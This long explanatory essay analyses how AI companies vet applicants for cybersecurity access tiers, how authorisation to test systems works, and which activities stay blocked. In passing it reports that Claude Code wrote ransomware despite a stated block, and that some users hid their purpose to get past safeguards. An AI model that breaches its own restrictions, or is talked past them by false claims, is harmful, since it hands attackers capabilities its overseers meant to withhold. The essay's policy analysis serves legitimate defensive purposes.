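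Detail in a stated use is some evidence that it is true, because people who are telling the truth tend to give more of it. In psychologists' comparisons of true and false accounts, the total amount of detail appears to be the best verbal clue to whether someone is telling the truth, according to *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*. The paper still advises against relying on it, partly because investigators rarely have time to transcribe an interview and count the details. That objection is weaker for an application, which is already in writing.

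Other studies separate details that an investigator could check from details that nobody could. In an experiment described in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, some participants gave a completely true statement and others a completely false one. The liars included significantly fewer checkable details, but the two groups did not differ in the number of uncheckable ones. According to *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, liars want to give plenty of detail because it makes them sound honest, but they worry that an investigator will look into it. They therefore prefer details that nobody can confirm, and avoid mentioning named witnesses, phone calls or receipts.

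The review cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies in which truth-tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by 0.42 standard deviations. The gap grew to 0.80 when interviewers asked people to include details that an investigator could check. Even then, if the scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of truth-tellers would give fewer checkable details than the average liar. A reviewer who rejected every applicant with few checkable details would turn away many honest ones.

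These results don't apply directly to access programmes. A few laboratories did most of the research, which was mainly about accounts of things people said they had already done. An applicant describes future work, can take as long as they like to prepare, and can get help from a language model. The review recommends more research on lies about intentions and on liars who know how the method works. The studies do support a modest change to application forms. Companies should ask for details they can check, rather than just more detail.

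### A worked example: from "security research" to a payment service

A hypothetical company sells concert tickets online, runs its own payment service, and pays outsiders who report flaws in it. Its security team applies for access and writes, "We do security research."

The team first names the system it will work on, a payment service that consists of one repository and the program built from it. The service connects to an outside company that processes card payments, so the team states that the processor's systems are excluded. Without that statement, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the team planned to attack another company's network. CISA's template similarly excludes suppliers' systems and directs reports about them to the supplier.

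A reviewer can also check the applicant's authority to run the tests. The ticket seller owns the code, and its head of engineering approves each test. The reviewer can look up the company's registration and web address, and could email the head of engineering at a company address. Permission is simplest to establish when the applicant owns the system, and harder when it belongs to a client or a volunteer project.

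The task needs more careful wording, because "testing the payment service" could cover anything from reading the code to stealing card numbers. The team wants to validate reports it has already received, and its engineers need to try to reproduce each flaw to find out whether it is real. The team therefore writes that it will reproduce reported flaws and develop each exploit only as far as necessary to show that the flaw is real and that the fix works.

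That description also identifies the result of each report, either a patch or a short note explaining why the report was wrong. The company could later show a reviewer a sample of the patches, with the sensitive parts removed.

Two named engineers will run the model. A third engineer, who doesn't run the tests, will review every exploit and patch. All the work will take place on a staging copy, a test duplicate of the service. The copy contains made-up card numbers and can't connect to the live service or the card processor, so an exploit that goes wrong can damage only the copy.

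Finally, the team explains why ordinary access isn't enough. The standard model reads the reports and suggests patches, but it won't write the input that triggers a flaw, and without that input the engineers can't test whether a patch works.

The finished statement is still short:

> We want help confirming flaws that outside researchers report in our payment service. We own the code, and our head of engineering approves each test. Two engineers will reproduce each report on a staging copy that holds made-up card numbers and can't reach the live service or our card processor. They will develop an exploit only far enough to show that the flaw is real and our fix works. A third engineer will review each exploit and patch. We will close each report with a patch or a note explaining why the report was wrong. The standard model suggests patches but won't write the input that triggers the flaw.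 We have attached the names and job titles of all four people.

A reviewer can now choose a tier. Confirming vulnerabilities and checking patches fall under Defense Access at Anthropic and Daybreak Blue at OpenAI, so the team has no obvious need for a higher tier. The reviewer can also tell which requests would fall outside the stated use. If an engineer asked the model to break into the card processor or hide a program on a stranger's server, the request would clearly not be part of validating bug reports.

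The reviewer can check the company's registration, web address and bug bounty program against public sources, but has to take on trust that the staging copy exists and that a third engineer reviews every patch. The company could provide a network diagram or a review record, but most reviewers probably won't ask for one at the lowest tier. The reviewer can still check whether the applicant owns the system, which is where a false claim would matter most.

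Here is another invented application, from a firm that wants to sound more impressive:

> Our offensive security practice leverages adversary emulation, coverage-guided fuzzing, symbolic execution and AI-assisted exploit-primitive synthesis across heterogeneous cloud-native, embedded and industrial attack surfaces. Aligned with leading frameworks and industry best practice, our multidisciplinary experts proactively identify, validate and operationalise high-severity weaknesses throughout the kill chain, delivering continuous assurance and measurable resilience outcomes to stakeholders facing advanced persistent threats.

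Fuzzing and symbolic execution are real techniques for finding software flaws. A competent tester might use everything on the list, and the firm may be honest. But "cloud-native, embedded and industrial attack surfaces" covers most of the world's computers, and the firm doesn't mention permission to test them. "Operationalise" could mean turning a weakness into a demonstration for a client or into a weapon. The promised results are assurance and resilience, which nobody can inspect, and the only people mentioned are "multidisciplinary experts". The firm doesn't say where it will run its tests or what the ordinary model refuses to do.

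An attacker could use the firm's access to break into a power company without doing anything the statement rules out. A careful reviewer would send the statement back with questions. A reviewer who judged by expertise might prefer it to the ticket seller's plain paragraph because it shows that the writer knows the field, but knowing the field doesn't show what the writer plans to do with the access.

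### Can't a malicious applicant write a specific lie?

An attacker could copy the ticket seller's statement, change the company name and submit it. Writing a convincing application used to take some knowledge and effort, which may have put off a few impostors, but a language model can now write one in seconds.

When tailored applications become easy to write, tailoring can become less closely linked to an applicant's success. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied about five million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. In April 2023, the site gave some users a tool that wrote cover letters to fit the employer's job description. Before then, workers whose letters closely matched the description were more likely to hear back from the employer. After the tool arrived, the correlation between a close match and a reply fell by 52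 per cent.

The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used it, so workers who had tailored their letters by hand lost much of the benefit. Employers instead gave more weight to the site's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs, and the score's correlation with callbacks rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues note that this shift may favour established workers over newcomers. They found no change in total hiring.

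*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) models the same problem economically. In its model, a tailored job application is a useful signal to employers because it takes effort to write. The paper then examines what happens when AI removes that effort and employers lose the signal.

Reviewers at AI companies have the same reason as employers to discount good writing, though hiring is only a rough comparison. Cui and colleagues measured how many keywords a letter shared with the job description, and a freelancer who sends a flattering letter usually has no criminal intent. If reviewers respond as employers did, by relying more on track records, new security firms will have a harder time getting access.

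A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on checking. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them (1 per cent) are malicious, and the company requires a specific statement of intended use. Of the honest applicants, 80 per cent can supply a statement that passes a check. The others write badly, can't reveal a client's name, or don't yet know what they will work on. Only 10 per cent of the malicious applicants can supply one, because most can't produce a real system, or a real person who will vouch for them.

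Suppose the company requires the same statement but doesn't check it. No more of the honest applicants pass, since those who couldn't write a specific statement still can't. But 85 per cent of the malicious applicants pass, because they only have to invent a specific use.

| Company's approach | Honest applicants approved | Malicious applicants approved | Malicious share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
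| No specific statement required | 9,900 | 100 | 1.00% |
| Specific statement required and checked | 7,920 | 10 | 0.13% |
| Specific statement required but not checked | 7,920 | 85 | 1.06% |

The last column comes from this formula, in which *m* is the fraction of malicious applicants who pass and *h* is the fraction of honest applicants who pass:

malicious share = (0.01 × *m*) ÷ (0.01 × *m* + 0.99 × *h*)

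With checking, *m* is 0.10 and *h* is 0.80, so about 0.13 per cent of approved applicants are malicious. Without checking, *m* rises to 0.85 and the malicious share to about 1.06 per cent. The requirement lowers that share only if malicious applicants are less likely than honest ones to pass. Without checking, they are slightly more likely to pass, so the approved group is no safer than the original applicants. The number of malicious users still falls from 100 to 85, but the company also refuses a fifth of the honest applicants. That is 1,980 refusals, or 132 for each malicious applicant it stops.

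Checking reduces the number of honest applicants refused to 22 for each malicious one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model can do. It seems too many if the model helps analyse malware, since defenders need that help every day and attackers gain little from it. It might be acceptable for a model that can take over a power grid's control system.

The result also depends on how good the checks are. If 40 per cent of malicious applicants got through instead of 10 per cent, the malicious share would be about 0.5 per cent, only half the starting share. Clearer instructions would mostly help honest applicants. If the company published a form with the seven elements and a good example, and 95 per cent of honest applicants could then complete it, the number of honest applicants refused would fall from 1,980 to 495, while the malicious share would barely change. A published example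 would also help impostors write better lies, but that matters less when their main difficulty is finding evidence to support the lie.

The main reason to prefer a specific statement, even though anyone can invent one, is that a false one takes much longer to support than to write. An impostor who claims to work on a ticket seller's payment service needs a company email address, has to appear among its staff, and risks exposure if the reviewer writes to the head of engineering. Someone who claims to do "security research" faces none of those problems.

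Some malicious applicants will be able to state a use that is specific enough to check. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have earned genuine bug bounty payments from two of the companies they were extorting. Such a person could submit a real record of responsible research and describe a real task. The same report describes biology researchers who concealed the purpose of their work to get past safeguards, although Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. Neither example shows how common such applicants are, so the 10 per cent in the calculation could be too low or too high.

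Details in a false statement can still help the company after it approves the applicant. If the impostor named the system the account would work on, activity against a different target is easier to notice and harder to explain. The company would also have an easier time showing that the customer broke its contract. A clever impostor will therefore keep the statement as broad as the reviewer allows, so reviewers have good reason to ask what a broad statement leaves out.

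### Research that can't name its result in advance

People who look for unknown flaws can't easily state an expected result. The ticket seller's engineers know which reports they have to validate, but a researcher who examines a program for the first time doesn't know whether it contains a flaw, what kind it might be, or who would have to fix it. If reviewers insisted on a named vulnerability and a planned patch, they would favour routine maintenance and shut out the people who find the most surprising problems. Some researchers would also invent a precise plan that they didn't intend to follow.

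European privacy regulators have faced a similar problem. European law requires medical researchers to specify a purpose for collecting personal data, but they often collect it before they know which studies will use it. In draft guidelines on scientific research, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) lets researchers limit the purpose to a field, such as cancer medicine, or to an expected outcome, such as better treatments based on genetic research. It does not accept "scientific research" alone as a sufficient purpose. Researchers who keep data for later projects must explain how they intend to use it, but they don't need a complete research plan.

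People who agree to such a use give what researchers call broad consent. It still applies if a project takes an unexpected turn, provided the work stays within the original field and what participants could reasonably expect. If a project falls outside the field, researchers have to ask for consent again. To make up for the vaguer purpose, the EDPB recommends that researchers keep participants informed as projects develop and consider further safeguards, such as consent that expires, controls on data access, or independent review of each new project.

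The guidelines protect people whose data researchers use, so they don't govern access to AI models. But the same approach would work for exploratory security research, because an applicant who can't name the flaw in advance can still set limits on the method, the class of targets and what happens to the findings.

Suppose a researcher wants to look for unknown flaws in programs that play video files. The class of targets could be open-source video players running on the researcher's own computers. The method could be to feed the programs damaged files, investigate any crashes, and develop an exploit only as far as necessary to show that a crash is dangerous. The researcher would report each confirmed flaw privately to the program's maintainers, give them a stated period to fix it, and publish nothing until that period ends. The expected result would be a set of these reports or, if no flaws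 turned up, a record of what the researcher tried.

Testing a live video-streaming service would clearly fall outside that statement, as would selling a flaw to a broker. A reviewer could also check the researcher's previous reports, if there are any, to see whether the researcher usually discloses what they find. CISA's template supports the idea that limits can be set before the research produces results, since its rules on targets, methods, stopping and disclosure apply to flaws that nobody has found yet.

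The disclosure plan is the weakest part because the reviewer can't know in advance whether the researcher will follow it. A flaw in a popular video player could be worth a lot of money to criminals or a government, so the researcher may be tempted to sell it. The company could reduce this risk by approving the work for six months and asking for a list of disclosed flaws before renewing approval. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes such an arrangement for exploratory work.

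Even generous limits will sometimes get in the way. The researcher might trace a crash to code that the video player shares with web browsers and phones. The flaw would then be far more important than expected, but it would also fall outside the stated class of targets. CISA advises researchers to get in touch before testing a system that isn't on the list. That works well if someone answers within a day or two, but a researcher who has to submit a new application and wait two weeks may fall behind an attacker who found the same crash.

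## Permission to test: own systems, clients and open-source software

In a bounded use case, the applicant names a system and the person who has agreed to the work. This agreement is the authorisation, and it distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in more than the technique does.

Someone who uses a published exploit to get into a hospital's unpatched server is carrying out a routine test if the hospital's management hired them to do it, but the same commands amount to an intrusion if nobody with authority at the hospital agreed.

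Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans users from exploiting vulnerabilities, gaining access or bypassing security controls without authorisation. It exempts lawful security research and testing if the user owns or operates the system, has the owner's authorisation, or stays within the scope of an authorised bug bounty programme or disclosure policy. OpenAI similarly limits Daybreak customers to working on systems, accounts, networks and data that they own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test or analyse. Both companies refuse some activities even if the owner consents.

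Permission has limits, and OpenAI counts dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization" as abuse. If a hospital hires a tester to examine its website for a week, the tester has no permission to examine its heart monitors or to test the website again a month later.

### Good-faith security research

People sometimes find flaws in systems that nobody asked them to test, and many of them mean well. The US Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors has a section titled *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, after the main US law against hacking. In that section, last updated in May 2022, the department tells prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the person intended and carried out good-faith security research.

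To meet the department's definition, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the findings primarily to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer. The department does not accept that looking for flaws in order to extort the owner is done in good faith, even if the person calls it research.

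The definition does not mention the owner's permission. Prosecutors could therefore decline to charge a researcher who confirmed a flaw in a stranger's website, did no harm and reported it. Anthropic could still suspend that researcher's account for using Claude to find the flaw.

The companies have not explained why their rule is stricter, but timing is a likely reason. A prosecutor judges good faith after the work, when there is evidence of what the researcher did with the flaw, while a company reviewing an application has to decide beforehand, when anyone can promise to behave well. A reviewer can confirm permission that an owner has already given. If a testing firm doesn't yet know who its next client will be, the reviewer can only check whether the firm normally gets permission before it starts.

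The US policy also gives researchers limited protection, because it guides prosecutors and creates no rights that a researcher could enforce. Krebs on Security reported that legal experts still advised caution, because researchers can't use the policy as a defence in court. NextJenSecurity's *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that a system's owner can still sue and that other countries have different laws. It lists only four European Union members that have enacted protections for security research: Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal.

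### When it is unclear whose permission counts

The companies' rule is easy to apply to a firm that tests its own website, but harder when the owner has never met the tester, several people own parts of the system, or the only person who could object is a criminal.

Bug bounty hunters test other people's systems, often without speaking to the owner first. Their permission comes from the programme's published rules. The Department of Justice's *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017) explains how an organisation can write such rules. The organisation can list the systems and methods it allows, as in CISA's template, and state that it considers anyone who follows the policy authorised under US hacking law.

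Anthropic's exemption covers bug bounty hunting as long as the hunter stays within the programme's scope. OpenAI's Daybreak guidance doesn't mention bounties, but a published scope looks like explicit authorisation to test the systems it lists. Neither company says what a hunter should do if the programme's rules don't address AI. An organisation that allowed "automated tools" years ago may not have expected an AI agent to try thousands of attacks overnight. NextJenSecurity warns that automation, especially with untested tools, may conflict with a researcher's duty to minimise harm. The safest course is to ask the organisation first, as with a system that the rules don't list.

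A researcher who downloads an open-source program and tests it on their own laptop isn't entering anyone else's computer. This work fits both companies' rules because the researcher owns and operates the test system.

Anthropic's policy is slightly unclear about who must authorise tests of open-source software. It bans finding vulnerabilities in "applications" without the authorisation of the "system owner", but a large open-source program may have hundreds of contributors who each own part of the code. Requiring consent from all of them would make most independent study of open-source software impossible. The more natural reading is that the system owner is whoever owns the computer running the program. On that reading, researchers may attack a copy on their own laptop but not a company's server that runs the same program.

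Suppose a researcher buys a smart lock and wants to test whether a thief could open it. The maker hasn't consented and might object. Both companies allow work on systems the user owns, so the researcher doesn't appear to need the maker's consent.

But the researcher doesn't own the copyright in the lock's software, and the licence may forbid taking the software apart. US copyright law has an exemption for security research. According to NextJenSecurity, the exemption covers devices that researchers own and have in their possession, as long as they test them outside live use. Anthropic requires the work to comply with the law, so a researcher in another country would have to check the rules there.

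Neither AI company says whether breaking a licence agreement makes the work unauthorised. The Department of Justice generally won't charge someone with exceeding authorised access merely for breaking a public website's terms of service, but the companies have not said whether they agree. Their rules are clearer about the server the lock connects to. Buying the lock doesn't give the researcher permission to test the server, because it belongs to the maker or a supplier.

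An analyst studying malware from a victim's network needs permission from the victim, who controls the network and the data on it, but not from the criminal responsible for the malware. Both companies list malware analysis among the permitted uses of their lowest tiers. OpenAI's August 2026 terms for businesses allow it as long as it doesn't enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorisation or give someone practical help with abuse. The same terms appear in *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay version of OpenAI's application form.

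The companies' rules are less helpful when the evidence leads outside the victim's network. Malware often contains the address of the server the attacker uses to control it. Getting into that server might reveal other victims, but it may belong to one of them, because attackers often work through computers they have taken over. The victim who hired the analyst can't give permission to enter someone else's machine. NextJenSecurity also advises caution with tools an intruder left behind, since touching them could set off unexpected functions or alert the attacker.

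The analyst may also find files stolen from people who have no connection with the client. OpenAI's rule covers data as well as systems, but the company doesn't say who can authorise the analysis of these files. The analyst may have to open them to find out whose they are.

An online shop that stores its data with a cloud provider might ask a tester to examine "all our systems". That data sits on the provider's servers, perhaps beside other customers' data. The Department of Justice warns that, without an agreement with the provider, the shop may lack the authority to let anyone else access those servers. The shop's contract with the provider may settle whether it has that authority.

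Anthropic requires permission from the system owner, and OpenAI requires explicit authorisation, but neither says whose permission counts when several parties have an interest in the system. If an online shop runs on a hosting provider's servers, it would be reasonable to let the shop authorise tests of its own website code, accounts and settings, and to require the provider's permission for tests of the servers. These tests can be hard to keep separate, because a flaw in the shop's code might give the tester control of a server that other businesses share. If that happens, the tester should stop and tell both the shop and the provider.

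A tester who honestly relied on the shop's word has some protection from US prosecutors, who must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's August terms contained no similar protection for honest mistakes. If a business's breach of those terms led a third party to make a claim against OpenAI, the business had to cover the cost, without the usual limits on its liability. A tester in this position should therefore get the provider's permission in writing, or at least read the contract that is supposed to contain it.

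### Internal and external use

A client's permission makes a test lawful in most cases, but it doesn't by itself let a security firm use its special access for that client. Anthropic distinguishes internal use, which is security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, from external use, which is work for customers or inside a product they use. Approval for any tier covers internal use, but the organisation needs further approval for each service or product it offers to customers.

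Anthropic counts independent bug bounty work as internal, even though the system belongs to someone else, because the hunter isn't working for a client. If a company hired the same hunter to test the same system, the work would be external.

Anthropic designed Red Team Access partly for penetration testing firms, which work mostly for clients. But approval for the tier doesn't cover client work, so a firm that passes the demanding review must still apply again before using the access for that work.

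Anthropic sorts external use by how much control the customer has over the model. OpenAI bars all customer-facing use under ordinary Daybreak access, but allows some of it through a separate partner programme.

| Arrangement | What the customer can do | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work from the firm's staff | Applications open | Partner programme |
| Constrained product | Use a security product without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Applications open for Defense Access, with data retention | Partner programme |
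| Unconstrained product | Use any other product, such as one that lets customers prompt the model | Not yet available | No published route |

In a managed service, the firm's staff use the model on code or systems that the customer owns or operates. The customer might receive a report or a patched program, but only after the staff review it. To apply, the firm explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. It also names a security contact and the company officer who signs off on the application. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

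A constrained product might be a scanner that checks a customer's code every night and lists the flaws it finds. Anthropic counts this as a product even if customers can only start the scan or change its settings. In October 2026 Anthropic accepted full applications only for managed services, but by early December it also accepted them for constrained products. A firm that serves customers without approval breaks the programme's terms, and Anthropic may remove it.

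OpenAI's rules are harder to apply to consultants. OpenAI allows Daybreak customers to test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation. But it also says they can't use Daybreak for their own customers, and that access is for "approved internal use only". A consultant who tests a client's website has the client's permission but is working for a customer. The August terms required a business to limit access to its own personnel, which the consultant could do, but they didn't say whether those personnel could use it on work for clients. A consultant would be wise to get OpenAI's answer in writing before starting.

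OpenAI directs firms with customer-facing work to its partner programme. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), partners can use Daybreak Blue or Red in their services and products, but their customers don't get direct access to the models. Safeguards can include defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the work. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes managed services in which the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the outcome.

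The programme also covers products. Digital IT News' *Darktrace Joins OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program* reports that Darktrace, a security company, plans to build OpenAI's models into its own systems. Darktrace will limit the model's inputs and outputs, and customers won't be able to use it as a general security assistant.

### Why approval does not pass to customers

A reviewer who approves a security firm has judged the firm's purpose, but not its customers' purposes. If the firm then sells a security chatbot built on the restricted model to 2,000 businesses, any of them could ask it for an exploit without the AI company knowing why. A criminal whose application the AI company rejected could buy a subscription from the firm instead.

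Neither company gives this explanation in full, but their rules are consistent with it. Anthropic already weighs the risk that an applicant will pass the capability on, and its limits on external use tighten as the customer gains more control over the model. In a managed service, an employee can ask the client to prove that it owns the system and can refuse a suspicious request. A constrained product prevents some misuse by design, because a customer who can only start a scan can't ask the model to write ransomware.

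These arrangements are better at preventing open-ended misuse than at catching customers who lie about ownership. A penetration test report may include a working exploit, so a dishonest client could get one without seeing the model's raw output. A customer could also upload stolen code to a scanner, which can't verify who wrote it. The AI company therefore depends on the security firm to check customers much as the company would check its own applicants.

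### The cost to small security firms

The extra approvals are likely to be hardest on small firms. A firm with four employees might offer penetration tests, code reviews and help after a break-in. If Anthropic treats these as three services, the firm needs three approvals on top of its tier. A large consultancy might need as many, but it can give the paperwork to a compliance department.

On Anthropic's Team plan, approved access applies to every user, and a firm can't reserve it for internal work. Anthropic tells firms on this plan not to serve customers from that account until it has approved the service. A firm that uses Claude for both its own security and its clients' ordinary work may therefore have to wait for approval or set up a separate account. Firms using Anthropic's developer platform can keep the two kinds of work in separate workspaces.

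Anthropic's instructions for external use refer to approved organisations and ask for the name of a company officer, so it is unclear whether a freelance tester approved as an individual could use them. Such a tester could hunt for bounties under Defense Access but might have no way to get approval to do the same work for a paying client.

OpenAI's partner programme is less predictable. A firm submits an expression of interest, and OpenAI gets in touch if the firm's work is a good fit. OpenAI doesn't promise a place, access to a model or a date by which the firm could launch its service. CyberScoop reported in August that OpenAI had announced partnerships with 16 major cybersecurity vendors, including Accenture, IBM, KPMG, Cisco and CrowdStrike, and more specialised firms such as NCC Group and SpecterOps. A small competitor could lose clients to these companies while it waits for an answer.

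Start-ups that want to build an interactive security assistant are worse off, because Anthropic isn't accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model. They can still build on the ordinary models, with the ordinary safeguards. But Anthropic and OpenAI both sell their own security products, so the restriction also protects them from some competition. The safety reason could still be valid, but this protection gives the companies less incentive to find a way to lift the restriction.

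The companies reply that controlled access still reaches many defenders. Anthropic says it wants to provide advanced capabilities "as widely as we responsibly can", and it has opened a second kind of external use since October. OpenAI argues that partners give organisations a practical way to benefit from its models without running their own specialised AI programme. For example, a small hospital with no security team could get help from a consultancy it already uses.

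That answer works well for the hospital but less well for a small testing firm that wants the hospital's business. The firm may know the hospital's systems better than a global consultancy and may charge less. The AI companies could reduce the burden without giving up control by approving a firm's standard way of working once, including how it confirms each client's permission. That approval would cover every service that follows the same method, and the firm would need a new one only if it gave customers more control over the model.

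## Activities refused to everyone, and activities approval can unlock

A model may refuse to help a tester even if they have an approved account and the system owner's written permission. Security work on these models falls into three classes. A company allows some activities for everyone by default. It blocks others, called adjustable categories, by default but unlocks them for approved users. Universal prohibitions apply to every user, including approved ones.

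Besides code review and patching, Anthropic allows threat modelling (anticipating how someone might attack a system), sorting security alerts, and finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code without approval. OpenAI gives a similar list for customers without Daybreak. Anthropic warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation, but approval can unlock both. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic uses its categories to decide whether Fable 5 should allow, monitor or block a prompt, so the company may still watch some of the work it lets through.

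Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page from July 2026, explains how the company separated the other two classes. High-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building offensive tools, has legitimate defensive uses, so defenders could apply to have the blocks adjusted. Prohibited use covered activities that are "almost always used maliciously" and have little or no defensive value. Anthropic said nobody could have those blocks adjusted "via self-serve application".

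In its Usage Policy, Anthropic says its universal standards prohibit certain activities for all users, but that it may tailor restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. It doesn't say which restrictions it would relax. An ordinary applicant therefore can't get a universal prohibition lifted, but a government customer may have terms that the public can't see.

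### Bans on a technique and bans on acting without permission

A company can ban a technique or an effect, such as the mass destruction of data, no matter how good the user's purpose is. It can instead ban an activity only when the user lacks permission, in which case approval depends on the user's purpose and the proof of it.

Anthropic's Usage Policy lists eight banned activities in its section on computer systems. Six are banned only without authorisation, including building tools that intercept communications and building automated tools that break into many systems at once. The other two bans have no such condition. One covers creating or distributing malware, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The other covers carrying out denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system until its users can't reach it, or building tools for them.

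The section ends with an exemption for authorised research, testing and tool development, which applies to all eight items. Read literally, it would let a company write ransomware to test its own network. The company might still get no help from Claude, because the policy sets out what users may do, while the safeguards determine what the model will help with. Anthropic says that running into a block doesn't by itself mean that the user has violated the policy.

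There is a good reason to ban some techniques even when the owner consents. Permission covers one test on one set of systems, but the tester keeps the code afterwards, and it would work just as well on a stranger's computer. The same is true of ordinary exploits, which approval can unlock, but defenders need those more. A team can't be sure that a patch works until it has tried something that triggers the flaw, whereas it can test its backups without working ransomware. Anthropic's July definition of prohibited use relies on much the same comparison.

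Other parts of the Usage Policy have no exemption for authorised testing. Under fraud, Anthropic bans generating content for phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. Red teams often send fake phishing emails to a client's staff, with the client's agreement, to see who clicks. An exercise the employer has approved arguably isn't fraud, but Anthropic's wording doesn't settle the point. The policy also bans helping to disrupt critical infrastructure, with no exception for owners. An authorised tester of a power grid therefore has to avoid causing an outage when showing that an attack would work.

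Anthropic also bans, in every tier, "any request with stated malicious intent", whatever the technique. Anyone may ask the model to review code, for example, unless they say they plan to rob the company that runs it. Most criminals will not state such a plan, so the rule mainly catches careless or unusually candid ones. It hardly restricts honest users, except possibly red teams. A red team imitating a criminal gang might ask the model to play someone who wants to steal a payroll database, and a classifier could mistake the role-play for real intent.

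### What changed at Anthropic in October 2026

When Anthropic approved an organisation in September 2026, under the old single-level programme, it gave three examples of work it would still block. These were ransomware development, mass data exfiltration (copying data out of a network) and command-and-control infrastructure (the servers and software an intruder uses to send instructions to computers they have taken over).

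The ban on ransomware was not airtight. Helton, whose approval in April came with the same exclusion, reported that Claude Code wrote ransomware anyway.

The October tiers come with a different list of bans, and several activities from the old one are missing.

| Activity | Before October 2026 | Under the October tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Developing exploits and offensive tools | Adjustable, with a single level of approval | Adjustable, but only from Red Team Access upwards |
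| Testing high-risk safety systems | Not mentioned | Blocked under Red Team Access; Specialized Access covers authorised tests |
| Command-and-control infrastructure | Blocked for everyone | Not mentioned; may count as offensive tool development |
| Mass data exfiltration | Blocked for everyone | Not mentioned |
| Ransomware | Development blocked for everyone | Deployment blocked under Red Team Access; development not mentioned |
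| Denial of service, mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion, election interference | Not among the examples in the approval email | Banned in every tier |

Anthropic already treated offensive tools as adjustable in July, so permitting them now is not a relaxation. The main change is in who can get permission. Under the old programme, Anthropic could lift its blocks on dual-use work, including basic penetration testing, for approved individuals. Individuals now qualify only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover exploit or tool development. Help Net Security reports that existing members keep their settings on earlier models, so some independent researchers may be able to do more with an old model than with a new one.

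The rules on critical infrastructure are clearer. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of Anthropic's announcement, says Red Team Access covers authorised tests of IT systems in critical sectors but not penetration tests of high-risk safety systems. An electricity company's red team could presumably use that tier to test the office network, but would need Specialized Access to test the controls that prevent a generator from overheating.

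The most important unclear case is command-and-control software, which red teams use to direct the computers they have broken into. It is hard to see how a firm could emulate a real adversary without it, so it never fitted Anthropic's description of activities with almost no defensive use. Anthropic may have dropped it from the list for that reason. But Anthropic introduces the new list with "including", so it may also ban things it doesn't name. A red team that depends on this software should ask before it plans an exercise around Claude.

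Anthropic's announcement mentions only deploying ransomware on a network, not writing it. Anthropic might now let approved red teams write ransomware for a controlled exercise, or it might just have chosen a shorter example. The second seems more likely, because Anthropic would probably have said so if it had relaxed such a well-known ban.

### OpenAI's two definitions of cyber abuse

OpenAI bans what it calls cyber abuse, a term it has defined in two ways. Its August 2026 terms listed techniques: unauthorised access, exploitation, credential theft, data exfiltration, malware or destructive capabilities, social engineering, evasion, lateral movement (going from one computer to others on the same network) and denial-of-service activity. The list also included helping sanctioned entities or identified malicious actors, a restriction based on who receives the help.

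On its current help page, OpenAI defines cyber abuse as compromising a system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. The definition includes dual-use activities carried out with malicious intent, without proper authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given.

The August list closely matches an ordinary penetration test, in which a hired tester might exploit a flaw, steal a password, avoid detection and move across the network with the client's permission. OpenAI made an exception for authorised security testing, provided that the work did not enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorisation or give "actionable assistance for abuse". The last condition is circular, because it depends on a definition of abuse that already includes exploitation. OpenAI's examples of acceptable work included "red-team planning", but it is unclear whether the exception covered the rest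 of a red team's work.

Under the newer definition, the same steps are not abuse if the tester has the client's permission and no malicious intent. The tester must meet both conditions. A bank employee whose manager has approved a test still commits abuse if they intend to sell what they find, and so does a well-meaning stranger who tests the bank without asking.

A reviewer can apply the definition that lists techniques without knowing anything about the user, but it covers a lot of honest work unless its exceptions are generous. The definition based on intent and authorisation comes closer to what makes an attack wrong, but the model can't determine either from a request. It is unclear whether the newer wording has replaced the older one for customers who accepted the August terms, so they would be wise to satisfy both definitions.

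OpenAI's additional terms for government customers were stricter. They prohibited "offensive operations", unauthorised access, "malware deployment or improvement", credential theft, phishing, data exfiltration, sabotage and denial-of-service activity, with no exception for authorised tests. A private company could argue that the general exception let it send fake phishing emails to its own staff, but a government department would have found that harder to argue.

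OpenAI has not explained the difference. One likely reason is that authorisation is weaker evidence when the applicant is a government. A company can authorise tests only of its own systems, but a state can order an attack on a foreign network, and the operation may be authorised under that state's own law. A flat ban on offensive operations means OpenAI does not have to decide whose authorisation to accept.

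### Three requests

A university wants to find out whether a published exploit works on its own mail server. Neither company bans the technique outright, and the university needs only the lowest tier, like the ticket seller that validates bug reports. It could need Anthropic's Red Team Access, which covers exploit development, if the published exploit doesn't work on its version of the software and the team asks for a new one.

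The second request comes from a testing company. A law firm has hired it to find out whether staff would notice a ransomware attack and whether the backups would survive, and has agreed to the test in writing. At Anthropic, the testers would need Red Team Access and approval to serve clients, which would cover breaking in and moving between computers. But Anthropic blocks the deployment of ransomware even at that tier. Under OpenAI's newer definition, the law firm's consent would seem to be enough to allow the test. Under the August terms, working ransomware might count as enabling real-world harm, since the testers could use it again elsewhere.

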